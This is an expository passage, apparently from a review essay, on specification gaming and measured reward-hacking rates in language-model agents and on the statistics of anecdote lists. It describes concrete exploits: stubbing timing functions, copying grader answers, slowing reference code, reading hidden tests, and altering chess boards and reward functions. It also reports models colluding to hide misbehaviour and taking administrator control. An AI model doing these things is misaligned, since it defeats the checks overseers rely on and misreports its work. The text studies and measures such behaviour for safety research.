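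Their flaws are of three types. In misweighting, the designer measures the right things but gives them the wrong importance. Suppose a traffic plan should be scored by commute time plus acceleration, which stands in for carbon emissions, and lower scores are better. Plan A scores 30 + 10 = 40 and plan B scores 25 + 20 = 45, so A is better. If the designer gives acceleration a tenth of its proper weight, the totals become 31 and 27, and the agent learns plan B. In an ontological flaw, the designer uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. In a scope flaw, the designer measures the right quantity in only part of the system, such as one stretch of road.

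This design avoids the lists' selection problem because the researchers chose the set of rewards in advance and then reported on all of them. But the rewards they chose were already flawed, so the experiment can't show how often designers write flawed rewards.

In the grid-world study by Booth and colleagues, which bears on that first factor, 16 of 30 experts (53 percent) wrote flawed rewards. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 36 to 70 percent. The project rate for that task would be 53 percent if agents exploited every flawed reward, and about 18 percent if they exploited a third of them. Either rate would make gaming in that toy task much more than an occasional curiosity.

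*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and the survey by Booth and colleagues both found that trial and error is the usual way to write a reward. Across the two studies, 30 of the 32 groups and practitioners who described their process had used it. The studies are not fully independent, because W. Bradley Knox worked on both.

### Where the stories mislead

In the games and simulated robots, gaming was less common than the stories suggest. A reader of the master list would not guess that two of three Q*bert runs missed the famous bug, that the Doom player went on to solve the real game, or that the Lego arm learned to stack. With GenProg and hand-written rewards, gaming was more common than the stories suggest. The anthology uses the word "sometimes" for GenProg, but nearly all of the tool's reported repairs were wrong. About half of the experts who tried to write a reward with only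 four values failed.

The difficulty of the intended solution may explain much of this contrast. In Q*bert, ordinary play already earned points, whereas the bug required an unusual series of jumps. GenProg could seldom find a correct patch but could easily delete a line. In the grid world, the unwanted behaviour maximised the reward. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies varied the difficulty while keeping the objective the same.

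### Reward design since 2025

The newest work on rewards replaces the human expert with a language model. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, unnatural movement was concentrated among the apparent successes, and its rate was much lower over all attempts. GenProg's failed patches followed the same pattern, but the two cases aren't directly comparable because unnatural movement is weaker evidence of gaming than a patch that doesn't work.

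Researchers have also continued to collect anecdotes. Dharna and colleagues present 26 from more than 100 researchers and conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". They mostly exclude staged tests and favour surprises that turned up during unrelated research, which makes their cases more natural but leaves no denominator for estimating how often such surprises occur. They describe 16 of the 26 accounts as newly documented, which suggests that researchers still have many stories they have never written down, although some accounts may be new recollections of famous events. For example, a DeepMind researcher contributed his memory of Move 37, AlphaGo's unconventional move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

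Another approach is to look for faults in the reward before anyone has a surprising result to report. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between different sets of behaviour. Suppose, in the bicycle experiment, that a person ranks reaching the goal above circling, and circling above falling over. The reward may instead rank circling first, which would put one of the three pairs in the wrong order. The designer could see this without training an agent.

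The researchers warn that the measure will mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. It also depends on which behaviours are compared. It would have caught the bicycle's fault only if someone had first thought of a rider who goes in circles.

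## Measured rates in language models

Since 2025, several teams have given language models hundreds of tasks, logged every command the models ran, searched the logs for gaming and published the rate along with its denominator. The rates range from 0 to 76 percent. The studies tested different models, but they also used different tasks, counted different units and defined gaming differently, and these choices can change the rate as much as a change of model does.

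In June 2025, METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that it found gaming in about 0.7 percent of runs on its general suite of software tasks. But on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, OpenAI's model o3 gamed the tasks in 30.4 percent of its runs. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) cites the RE-Bench figure as a reason to make tests harder to exploit.

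Research engineering tasks give an agent more chances to game the score than most software tasks do. A typical task asks for a faster program or a more accurate model, so a higher score is always possible, and the agent usually has to run the scoring code to check its progress. KernelBench, for example, asks for fast graphics processor code and times it with an ordinary Python function. An agent can replace that function with one that always returns zero, and the benchmark then records an infinite speed-up however slow the code is.

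Reading the scoring code also helps an agent find exploits. Zhong and colleagues told agents to look for exploits in a KernelBench task that compares each solution with a reference program. Twice, agents that could read the scoring code slowed the reference program down, which made their own code look up to 93,862 times faster. Agents that couldn't read the scoring code never found this trick in 49 attempts.

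A suite's rate is an average over its tasks:

R = Σ w_t r_t

where r_t is the rate on task t and w_t is the share of runs spent on that task. If METR had pooled nine general runs with every research run, it would have reported 3.7 percent. With equal numbers of each, it would have reported 15.6 percent. The models would have behaved the same way in both cases.

The rate on a single task can be far above its suite's average. Rogero reproduces a table from METR's post that lists rates for several wordings of one request. With the original wording, the model gamed the task in 80 percent of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 percent, and asking the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended resulted in a rate of 95 percent.

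The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often models tried to cheat in its tests of hacking skill. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, while staying within the limits it was given. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Each figure could be off by about 3 points either way, so the differences among the three GPT models may be due to chance. AISI found no clear trend in cheating rates as capability increased.

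### Clear problems and ambiguous ones

*EvilGenie* deliberately makes gaming easy by putting the test script and most of the test answers in the agent's folder. An agent can copy the answers into its program or edit the tests. The benchmark uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming puzzles. The tests are fair for 145 of the problems. For the other nine, they accept only one of several correct answers or contradict the problem statement, so an honest program may have little chance of passing.

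Three commercial coding agents gamed problems in 14 of 462 attempts, or 3 percent. Nine of the 14 cases occurred on ambiguous problems, which make up 6 percent of the set. The rate on fair problems was 1.1 percent. Codex, OpenAI's agent, gamed one of the 145 fair problems and four of the nine ambiguous ones.

The split between ambiguous and fair problems depended partly on what the agents did. GPT-5 identified seven ambiguous problems in advance, and the researchers added two more while reviewing runs. Reviewers mostly looked at runs that a test or an automated judge had flagged, so an ambiguous problem that no agent gamed was less likely to be reclassified. This would raise the measured gaming rate for ambiguous problems and lower it for fair ones.

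The definition of gaming matters even more for Anthropic's Claude Code, which copied test answers into its code on 2.1 percent of the fair problems. On another 20.7 percent it wrote what the researchers call a heuristic solution, such as a program that works out small cases properly and returns 0 for every large one. They count this as misbehaviour but not as reward hacking, because it could be an agent's best effort at a problem it can't solve. Claude Code's rate would be about 23 percent if both were counted.

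### A shortcut beside an honest route

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that an agent can finish honestly but that also contain a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to pick out certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. The log's folder also contains the grading program's answer file. An o3 agent listed the folder and copied the answers in two steps. Thaman's software recorded the run as both correct and an exploit.

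The rates ran from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They appear to be percentages of 180 tasks. Thaman gave each model 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven linked tasks, and counting each link separately gives 40 + 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 7) = 180. One exploit in 180 is 0.6 percent, the rate the paper reports for DeepSeek-V3, and 25 are 13.9 percent. Counting each chain as one run would give only 75 runs, and a single exploit would then be 1.3 percent.

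If the denominator is 180 attempts, a model with no exploits could still have a true rate of nearly 2 percent. The uncertainty is larger than that, because an agent that fakes one step of a chain may well fake the next. Thaman also found that models with rates near zero on the standard tasks gamed harder versions more often, so the 0 percent doesn't carry over to harder ones.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training. R1-Zero then went through reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages gaming, though Thaman notes that their later training also differed in other ways.

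Thaman then hardened the environment, for example by removing the folder with the grader's files. This cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent. The agents completed as many tasks as before.

The 21 text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* contain planted flaws, such as a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the game's code. Because the researchers know where each flaw is, software can record when an agent uses it. Twelve models exploited the flaws at average rates from 8.5 percent (GPT-5.4) to 28.5 percent (Grok 4.1 Fast). Models ranked differently depending on the flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate for exploiting planted bugs, at 8 percent, but the second highest for reading a file that revealed its opponent's instructions, at 34 percent.

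These rates are the share of three-game sequences in which the agent gamed at least one game. The average over all models was 17.2 percent. If agents gamed only one game in each of those sequences, the rate per game would be 5.7 percent, and if they gamed all three it would be 17.2 percent. The researchers found that an agent that has gamed once nearly always does so again, so the true rate per game is probably well above 5.7 percent.

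*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates. The agents in the study build programs that predict a number or a label from a table of synthetic data. An agent sees its program's score on a public test set, and the researchers later score the same program on hidden data.

In one task many rows come from the same source, for instance the same device. The number to predict is

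y = βᵀx + b + noise

where x holds the 50 measurements in a row, β is a set of weights that an honest program can learn, and b is an offset that belongs to the device and has nothing to do with the measurements. An agent can recover b by averaging earlier rows from the same device. This improves the public score but doesn't help on the hidden data, where every device is new. In a second task, test rows have near-copies in the training data. In a third, the labels are coin flips, so nobody can honestly do better than chance.

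Each of seven agents attempted 180 tasks, and two language models judged every run. The gaming rate ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged 57.1 percent. Agents gamed the device task in 82.5 percent of runs, the near-copies in 72.5 percent and the coin flips in 16.3 percent. Leaving out the coin flips raises the average to 77.5 percent, so the 57.1 percent figure depends on the researchers' choice to give the three kinds of task equal shares.

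Kimi K2.5's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the remaining runs, its rate was 46.8 percent.

Using a device's history could be ordinary good practice if the finished program will serve the same devices, which may explain some of the cases. It can't explain most of them, because the average rate fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent in the half of the runs whose instructions included a rule against this kind of shortcut. The instructions in the other half asked only for the best score and gave no warning about generalising to new devices.

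### Tasks with no honest way to a full score

Some benchmarks make it impossible to succeed honestly. Thaman describes one called ImpossibleBench, in which the tests contradict the task, so any program that passes them must have exploited something and needs little further judging. However, the result applies only to cases where agents can't succeed honestly.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of them outside programming. Several work like ImpossibleBench. For example, a sales agent on the last day of the quarter doesn't have enough valid sales in its inbox to reach its quota. A data-entry agent has to summarise an article whose file is empty. In two programming settings, one of the tests expects a wrong answer. The programming agents can decline to submit.

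The settings use different measures. The sales figure is the share of runs in which the agent reaches its quota. In the customer service setting, the agent should send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The score is how much more often it withholds the link from rude customers than from friendly ones, and a negative difference counts as zero.

Setting differences in one direction to zero pushes the score up slightly. Suppose a model withholds the link half the time, whoever the customer is, and the researchers run 100 conversations with each kind of customer. Chance differences in the other direction would still count, so the model would score about 2.8 percent on average without favouring anyone.

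Grok 4 had the highest rates across the eight settings, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. A newer Claude model had the highest rate of any agent in Prasad and colleagues' data tasks, and another had the 0 percent rate in Thaman's tasks. Newer models may behave differently, but a ranking from one benchmark is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning. The rate rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. On average it rose by 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others. Part of the rise may come from greater ability, because some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in settings such as data entry to reach the loophole.

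### Gaming measured as a gap

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure something other than a share of runs. Their 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system kernel. The agent sees tests that check each feature separately, and the researchers keep back tests that combine the features. Their measure is

Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes and s_test is the share of hidden tests. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its search for solutions.

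Zhao and colleagues count both gaming and some mistakes as reward hacking, so their results don't mean that Claude Code gamed 43 to 48 percent of its tasks. One agent plainly did game a task, by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. But an agent can also build a database whose features work separately and fail together because it made mistakes. The gaps were larger for weaker models and larger programs, which is also what one would expect from ordinary bugs.

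### Loopholes that nobody planted

The remaining approach is to search existing benchmarks for loopholes that their makers left by accident. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks in which an agent types commands and a program checks the result. They told models to pass each check without doing the task as intended, and ran more than 40,000 trials. In 395 tasks, at least one trial found a hack. After further trials and some checks by hand, they confirmed 331 tasks as hackable, or 17.8 percent of those screened.

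Zhong and colleagues, a team with the same members, report 323 tasks out of 1,968, or 16 percent. The five benchmarks share tasks, so the total of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice, while the 323 counts each task once. Counting each task once in the total as well gives 323 out of 1,860, or 17.4 percent.

One task asks for a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions, and an agent replaced the program that lists the resolutions with a script that prints the three expected lines. Most of the hacks were duller. In 62 percent of them, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic, much like the patches GenProg produced by deleting code.

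| Source | What it counts | How the tasks were chosen | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's June 2025 post | Runs | General software tasks | METR | About 0.7% |
| METR's June 2025 post | Runs by o3 | Research engineering tasks | METR | 30.4% |
| AISI | Runs | Tests of hacking skill | AISI | 9.1% to 14.1% for four models |
| *EvilGenie* | Attempts at fair problems | 145 hard programming problems | Software and language models, then people | 0.7% to 2.1% |
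| *EvilGenie* | Attempts at ambiguous problems | 9 problems with faulty tests | Software and language models, then people | 22% to 44% |
| Thaman | Apparently, task attempts | Tasks with a shortcut and an honest route | Fixed rules applied to logs, with a hand check | 0% to 13.9% |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | Sequences of three games | 21 games with planted flaws | Software | 8.5% to 28.5% |
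| Prasad and colleagues | Runs | Three data tasks with planted shortcuts | Two language models | 20.8% to 76.1% |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | A different measure in each setting | Eight settings built to allow gaming | A separate rule for each setting | 32% to 170% relative rise after reinforcement learning |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and hidden test scores | 30 programming tasks | Hidden tests | 43 to 48 points for Claude Code |
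| Bercovich and colleagues | Tasks | 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks | A language model, with spot checks | 331 hackable (17.8%) |

### Filters inside the benchmarks

A benchmark measures a rate over a known set of tasks, but its designers choose those tasks. Planting a loophole in every task makes loopholes far more common than in ordinary work, and software that monitors only the planted ones misses any others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants two in each task, a hidden solution and a readable copy of the tests. It acknowledges that it detects only the use of these two, so an agent that exploits a different loophole is counted as honest. To limit the problem, it starts from a revised set of 89 tasks that should contain fewer accidental loopholes.

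Screening can also produce a misleading rate. In the second stage of *Terminal Wrench*, 3,632 of the 6,289 attempts on the 331 confirmed tasks, or 58 percent, are hacks. Bercovich and colleagues had already dropped the tasks in which no hack turned up, and they had told the models to hack. The 58 percent is therefore no more useful for estimating how often models hack than the fact that every entry on the master list is a case of gaming. Even under these conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42 percent of its attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 2 percent. Bercovich and colleagues accurately present the collection as a resource for studying exploits.

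Other choices remove tasks where gaming is likely. Before Zhong and colleagues patch a benchmark's checks, they ask a model to solve each task and exclude those it fails four times, because they need an honest solution to confirm that the patch still accepts legitimate work. This removes the hardest tasks, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that gaming generally rises with difficulty, for example when a word game allows fewer guesses.

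Automated judges make mistakes in both directions, and their effect depends on how common gaming is. If the true rate is r, the judge catches a share s of gamed runs and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones, then

flagged share = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Bercovich and colleagues tested a language model as a judge of their own logs. When they set it to flag 5 percent of honest runs, it caught 82 percent of the hacks. Such a judge would flag 28 percent of runs if 30 percent were hacks, but 5.5 percent if only 0.7 percent were hacks, and in the second case about nine in ten of the flagged runs would be honest. When the researchers removed the written reasoning from the logs and left only the actions, the judge caught 44 percent of the hacks.

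Checking flagged cases by hand can remove false alarms, but it doesn't find exploits the judge missed. Thaman also had a sample of 50 unflagged runs checked by hand, and none contained an exploit. That is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out that the judge missed exploits in 5 percent of the unflagged runs, which would nearly double an average rate of 6.5 percent.

Judges also disagree about what counts as gaming. The two models that judged the data tasks for Prasad and colleagues agreed on 93.6 percent of all runs, but on the coin-flip task one found gaming in 11.7 percent of runs and the other in 21.0 percent. Agents on that task often read the test labels and used them to choose between candidate programs, and under the judging instructions, reading the labels wasn't gaming in itself. *EvilGenie* similarly reports that most of its judges' apparent errors on ambiguous problems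 were cases that a reasonable person could have called either way.

Researchers who look only at successful runs will also miss cases of specification gaming. In *EvilGenie*, for example, Claude Code sometimes copied in a few test answers and still failed the tests it could see.

### From a loophole to ordinary work

A rate measured with a planted flaw shows how often an agent exploits a loophole when one is present. As with flawed rewards, the rate over ordinary work also depends on the share of tasks that contain a loophole, so the two must be multiplied. The nearest available figure for that share is the 17.8 percent from *Terminal Wrench*. Multiplying it by the 17.2 percent average from the text games gives 3.1 percent, and multiplying it by the 57.1 percent average from the data tasks gives 10.2 percent.

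Both results are rough because the factors come from different models and tasks. They could be too high, since agents told to look for a loophole will find some that an agent just doing the task would never notice. They could also be too low, because even 40,000 trials don't find every exploit. Public benchmark tasks also differ from ordinary work because they come with an automatic check, which the hacks exploit, while much of what people ask of a model has no check.

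Evidence from real use is thinner. Rogero cites the research organisation Transluce, which searched transcripts of coding sessions between people and AI agents for cases where the agent lied about having succeeded or weakened the checks on its work. It rated nearly 2 percent of the transcripts as severe. These behaviours only partly overlap with specification gaming, since an agent that deletes a test may have satisfied a literal objective, but one that falsely tells its user that a bug is fixed may not have.

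Other high rates depend on which attempts are counted. Rogero also reports a study by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, in which a language model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a benchmark built from past software fixes. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful solutions as retrieving a known fix instead of working one out. If 60 percent of the attempts had succeeded, a number chosen only for illustration, this would be 38 percent of all attempts. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80 percent of its attempts on an early version of a test called MirrorCode. A test still in development is likely to have more exploitable flaws than a finished one.

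### What developers disclose

The companies that train these models have by far the largest samples for measuring rates. They can log every training episode, and some monitor how their own staff use the models. To interpret a rate from these logs, readers would need to know the number of episodes, how the company detected exploits, and how many tasks it repaired or removed after finding an exploit.

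Few developer disclosures give the share of training episodes or customer sessions that involve specification gaming. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic measured exploit rates for its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models in realistic programming environments, but gave few details and didn't release the tests. Rogero's September 2026 overview draws on posts and technical reports from several developers, and none of the developers' figures in it is such a share. In the case where Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, Anthropic counted two successful and sixteen failed attempts to recover the answers. Rogero describes incidents at OpenAI without giving a rate.

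One of those incidents shows why a company's own count could be too low. For more than two months, OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for managing software, at first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. Its logs might have supplied a denominator for those months, but any count of incidents it had published in June would have missed this one.

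Outside evaluators see some unpublished material, subject to restrictions. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI shared incidents from its internal use of the model, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. It also warns readers not to treat the post as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reports that the incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, but it doesn't give the number of incidents.

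### Three results for one model

That evaluation also shows how much a measure of ability can change depending on how gaming is treated. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR estimates it by running the model on tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve to its successes and failures. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it submitted intermediate answers that contained code for revealing the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

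METR therefore had to decide what a run with cheating counts as, and calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. Counting cheating as failure gives no credit for tasks the model might have solved honestly if it had tried, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do.

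Excluding the cheating runs would be neutral only if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the end of the curve, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. All three estimates also depend on METR having caught the cheating, because a gamed run that it missed would have counted as a success under every method, including the one that gave 11.3 hours.

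## What a filtered list can and cannot prove

Lists of specification gaming cases leave out the runs in which a model behaved honestly, which benchmarks count. People cite these lists as evidence that gaming happens, that it is common and that it takes many forms. The missing runs weaken the evidence for these claims to very different degrees, and Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows by how much.

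### Bayes' rule with a coin

Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and you think the two equally likely. You toss it and get heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so the toss favours the two-headed coin by 2 to 1. A second head makes it 4 to 1. As a formula:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

Here P(evidence | A) is the probability of the evidence if hypothesis A is true, and the fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is about equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio near 1 and should change nobody's mind. A single tail would settle the question, because a two-headed coin can't land tails.

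Suppose a friend tosses the coin out of sight, as often as she likes, and mentions only the heads. She will eventually get a head whichever coin she has, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Her 62nd head is no more informative than her first unless you know how many times she tossed. People who send specification gaming cases to a curator likewise report the cases they find and leave out the systems that didn't game their specifications.

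### What one verified case refutes

One verified case of specification gaming disproves the claim that gaming never happens, even if the case comes from a filtered list, because filtering can hide cases but can't turn honest behaviour into gaming.

The case has to be verified, because a good story can spread even if the event never happened. Suppose the story of the drone and its operator had a 90 percent chance of spreading if some drone had behaved that way, and a 60 percent chance if none had. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a prior probability of 50 percent only to 60 percent. If anyone can run the simulator and watch the behaviour, the chance that a false story spreads falls almost to zero, and the ratio becomes very large.

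Having more entries on a filtered list strengthens the evidence that at least one is true, but it doesn't help estimate how often specification gaming occurs. If ten entries each had an even chance of being false, independently of one another, the chance that all ten were false would be about one in a thousand.

The lists therefore prove beyond reasonable doubt that gaming occurs, but few people deny it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) is one of the most sceptical papers about evidence of AI misbehaviour, and even it accepts that a large literature reports specification gaming.

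### The 62 entries and a 63rd

In the earlier illustration of 10,000 projects, the frequency of gaming could be 1 percent or 30 percent. The earlier formula gives the expected number of entries in each case.

| What a reader believes about the pass rate | Expected entries at a 1% project rate | Expected entries at a 30% project rate | Rate that 62 entries favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 2% | 2 | 60 | 30%, overwhelmingly |
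| It is 60% | 60 | 1,800 | 1%, overwhelmingly |
| Either, with equal probability | 2 or 60 | 60 or 1,800 | Neither |

The last row follows from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of a count when events occur independently. The chance of getting exactly 62 entries is about 4.9 percent if 60 are expected, and practically zero if 2 or 1,800 are expected. In both worlds, there is a 50 percent chance that the pass rate is the one that leads to 60 expected entries, so the probability of 62 is about 2.4 percent in each and the likelihood ratio is 1.

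A reader could estimate the pass rate using other evidence. If agents exploit every flawed reward, and designers everywhere write flawed rewards as often as the experts in the grid-world exercise did, 53 percent of the time, there would be 5,300 cases and a pass rate of about 1.2 percent. But all the information about frequency then comes from the exercise, and the list only helps to estimate how many cases it omits.

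A 63rd entry would raise the product of the two rates from 0.0062 to 0.0063. The implied pass rate would rise from 2.07 to 2.10 percent if the project rate is 30 percent, and from 62 to 63 percent if it is 1 percent. The reader still couldn't tell which project rate was correct. Even doubling the list to 124 entries would only exclude project rates below 1.24 percent, compared with 0.62 percent now.

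One new entry on the list is weak evidence of how common specification gaming is, even for a reader who knows the pass rate. Suppose 2 percent of cases pass the filter and 10,000 new projects start next year. The probability of at least one new entry would be 86 percent if 1 percent of projects had a case of specification gaming, and almost 100 percent if 30 percent did. The likelihood ratio is 1.16, which would raise a reader's belief in the higher rate from 50 percent to only 54 percent. The year's total would be much stronger evidence, because it would be around 2 at the lower rate and around 60 at the higher one.

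### Variety

Selection does less to weaken the claim that specification gaming takes many forms. Each genuine entry of a new type proves that the type exists, and filtering can only remove types from a list, so at least as many types exist as the list contains.

A filtered list can't show how varied cases usually are, because curators and contributors prefer cases that differ from those already listed. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 cases of gaming, a program passes its tests without doing anything useful, and the other 100 cases are each unique. A curator who accepts the common type once and half of the unique cases ends up with 51 entries of 51 different types. A reader of that list would think no two failures were alike, even though a single fix would have prevented 900 of the 1,000 cases.

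The example resembles real cases. Most of GenProg's plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality, and 62 percent of the hacks that Bercovich and colleagues collected contained no real logic.

The effect also spoils a standard method for estimating how many types remain unseen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed that the chance of the next observation being a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. For the full set of 1,000 cases, that is 100 / 1,000, or 10 percent. For the curated list, it is 51 / 51, or 100 percent. Anyone who applied the rule to a list with the repeats removed would wrongly conclude that there will always be new loopholes to find.

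### One loophole and fifty

Krakovna argues that closing one loophole looks easy but closing fifty does not. Fifty examples are good evidence against a designer's belief that exploits are easy to foresee, since each fix looks obvious only after somebody has described the exploit.

She also concludes that closing loopholes one at a time won't scale. Whether she is right depends partly on how many loopholes threaten the same design. Suppose a designer has a 2 percent chance of missing any given loophole. If one task had all fifty, the chance of a clean design would be 0.98^50, or 36 percent. With five, it would be 90 percent. The entries on the list come from about fifty different projects, and the designer of the boat's reward did not have to consider the bottom face of a Lego brick. Projects in which one repair led straight to the next exploit, such as the hide-and-seek game, support her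 conclusion better than the length of the list does.

Her argument requires the total number of carefully written objectives, including those that worked the first time. Patching the failures would be a reasonable policy if nine in ten worked, but designers would need a general solution if only one in ten did.

Nobody has counted the specifications that worked on the first attempt, and the two nearest figures measure different things. In Booth and colleagues' exercise, 14 of 30 experts wrote a reward without a serious flaw, although they had only four numbers to choose. Bercovich and colleagues found no hack in the first round of trials for 1,465 of 1,860 benchmark tasks, or 79 percent, even though they had told the models to look for one. The benchmark tasks may not have been first attempts, because benchmark makers often revise their tasks.

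### Cherry-picked and toy-like

Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers or users don't share, by comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers repeated the story as evidence that apes could combine words creatively, but they had no record of how often she produced meaningless combinations. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs, and the field lost its funding.

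Summerfield and colleagues' criticism is about scheming, but most of it also applies to lists of gaming cases. They recommend giving a count with every example and clearly describing the circumstances. The master list lacks these counts.

They also answer a common defence of collecting anecdotes, that anecdotes are good enough for anyone worried about the worst case. Their analogy is a tennis player who calls a serve out when it was in. One bad call could be a mistake, and only a pattern would show that the player cheats.

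The analogy has less force against the better-documented gaming cases. A claim about scheming concerns a tendency of the model, which a single run can't establish. The boat case also shows a loophole in the scoring, which awards points for reappearing targets in a lagoon far from the finish line. Anyone can check this without training another agent. A single run is enough to reveal the loophole, but not to estimate how many agents would find it.

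Other critics object that the examples are toys. In *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims?*, rosehadshar (2023) praised the existing collections of specification gaming but noted that almost all of the examples came from demonstrations or toy environments, not from systems in actual use, and asked readers for real cases because many people would find these the most convincing. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly call some earlier test suites toyish and unrealistic. They still included some unrealistic settings because these are easy to run, and they kept the exploits simple so that weaker models could find them too.

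Krakovna and colleagues, in a 2020 post published by Google DeepMind, attribute gaming to a badly specified task and not to a fault in the learning algorithm. An algorithm that finds a high-scoring exploit is working as it should, so a better algorithm won't remove the problem, in a toy or anywhere else. This is a good argument that the mechanism carries over to deployed systems. It doesn't establish how often gaming happens there, since developers test products more thoroughly than they test a racing game, and may also be less willing to publish what they find.

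Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems misbehaving in ordinary use, and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. In one, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard, then invented data to make the fix appear to work. The researchers call such incidents "real-world proofs of existence", and showing that a behavior exists doesn't require a count of all AI interactions. Many of the 698 involve disobedience or deception without any gaming of an objective, and some may be mistakes. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 516 of the incidents got a 5, the lowest score that qualified.

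### Scores for the reward hacking studies

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* examined 19 studies of eight dangerous properties, one of them reward hacking. Three raters independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure (construct validity), whether it covered the whole concept (content validity) and whether its findings would carry over to other settings (external validity). They rated each type of validity "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, a positive finding was "weakly plausible" if the ratings were mostly "caution" and "highly plausible" if they were mostly "reasonable". These labels describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk.

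| Reward hacking study | Construct | Content | External | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) | Reasonable | Caution | Caution | Weakly plausible |
| Denison and colleagues (2024) | Caution | Caution | Caution | Weakly plausible |

Bondarenko and colleagues had language models play chess against a strong chess program, and some of the models altered the board. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1 percent of attempts, but it persisted after further training meant to remove it.

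The raters gave the chess study their top mark for construct validity but noted that it defined gaming imprecisely. Summerfield and colleagues criticize the definition more harshly. They accept that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, but object that the study's definition of a hack also covers moves that were merely unexpected, which might just be bad chess.

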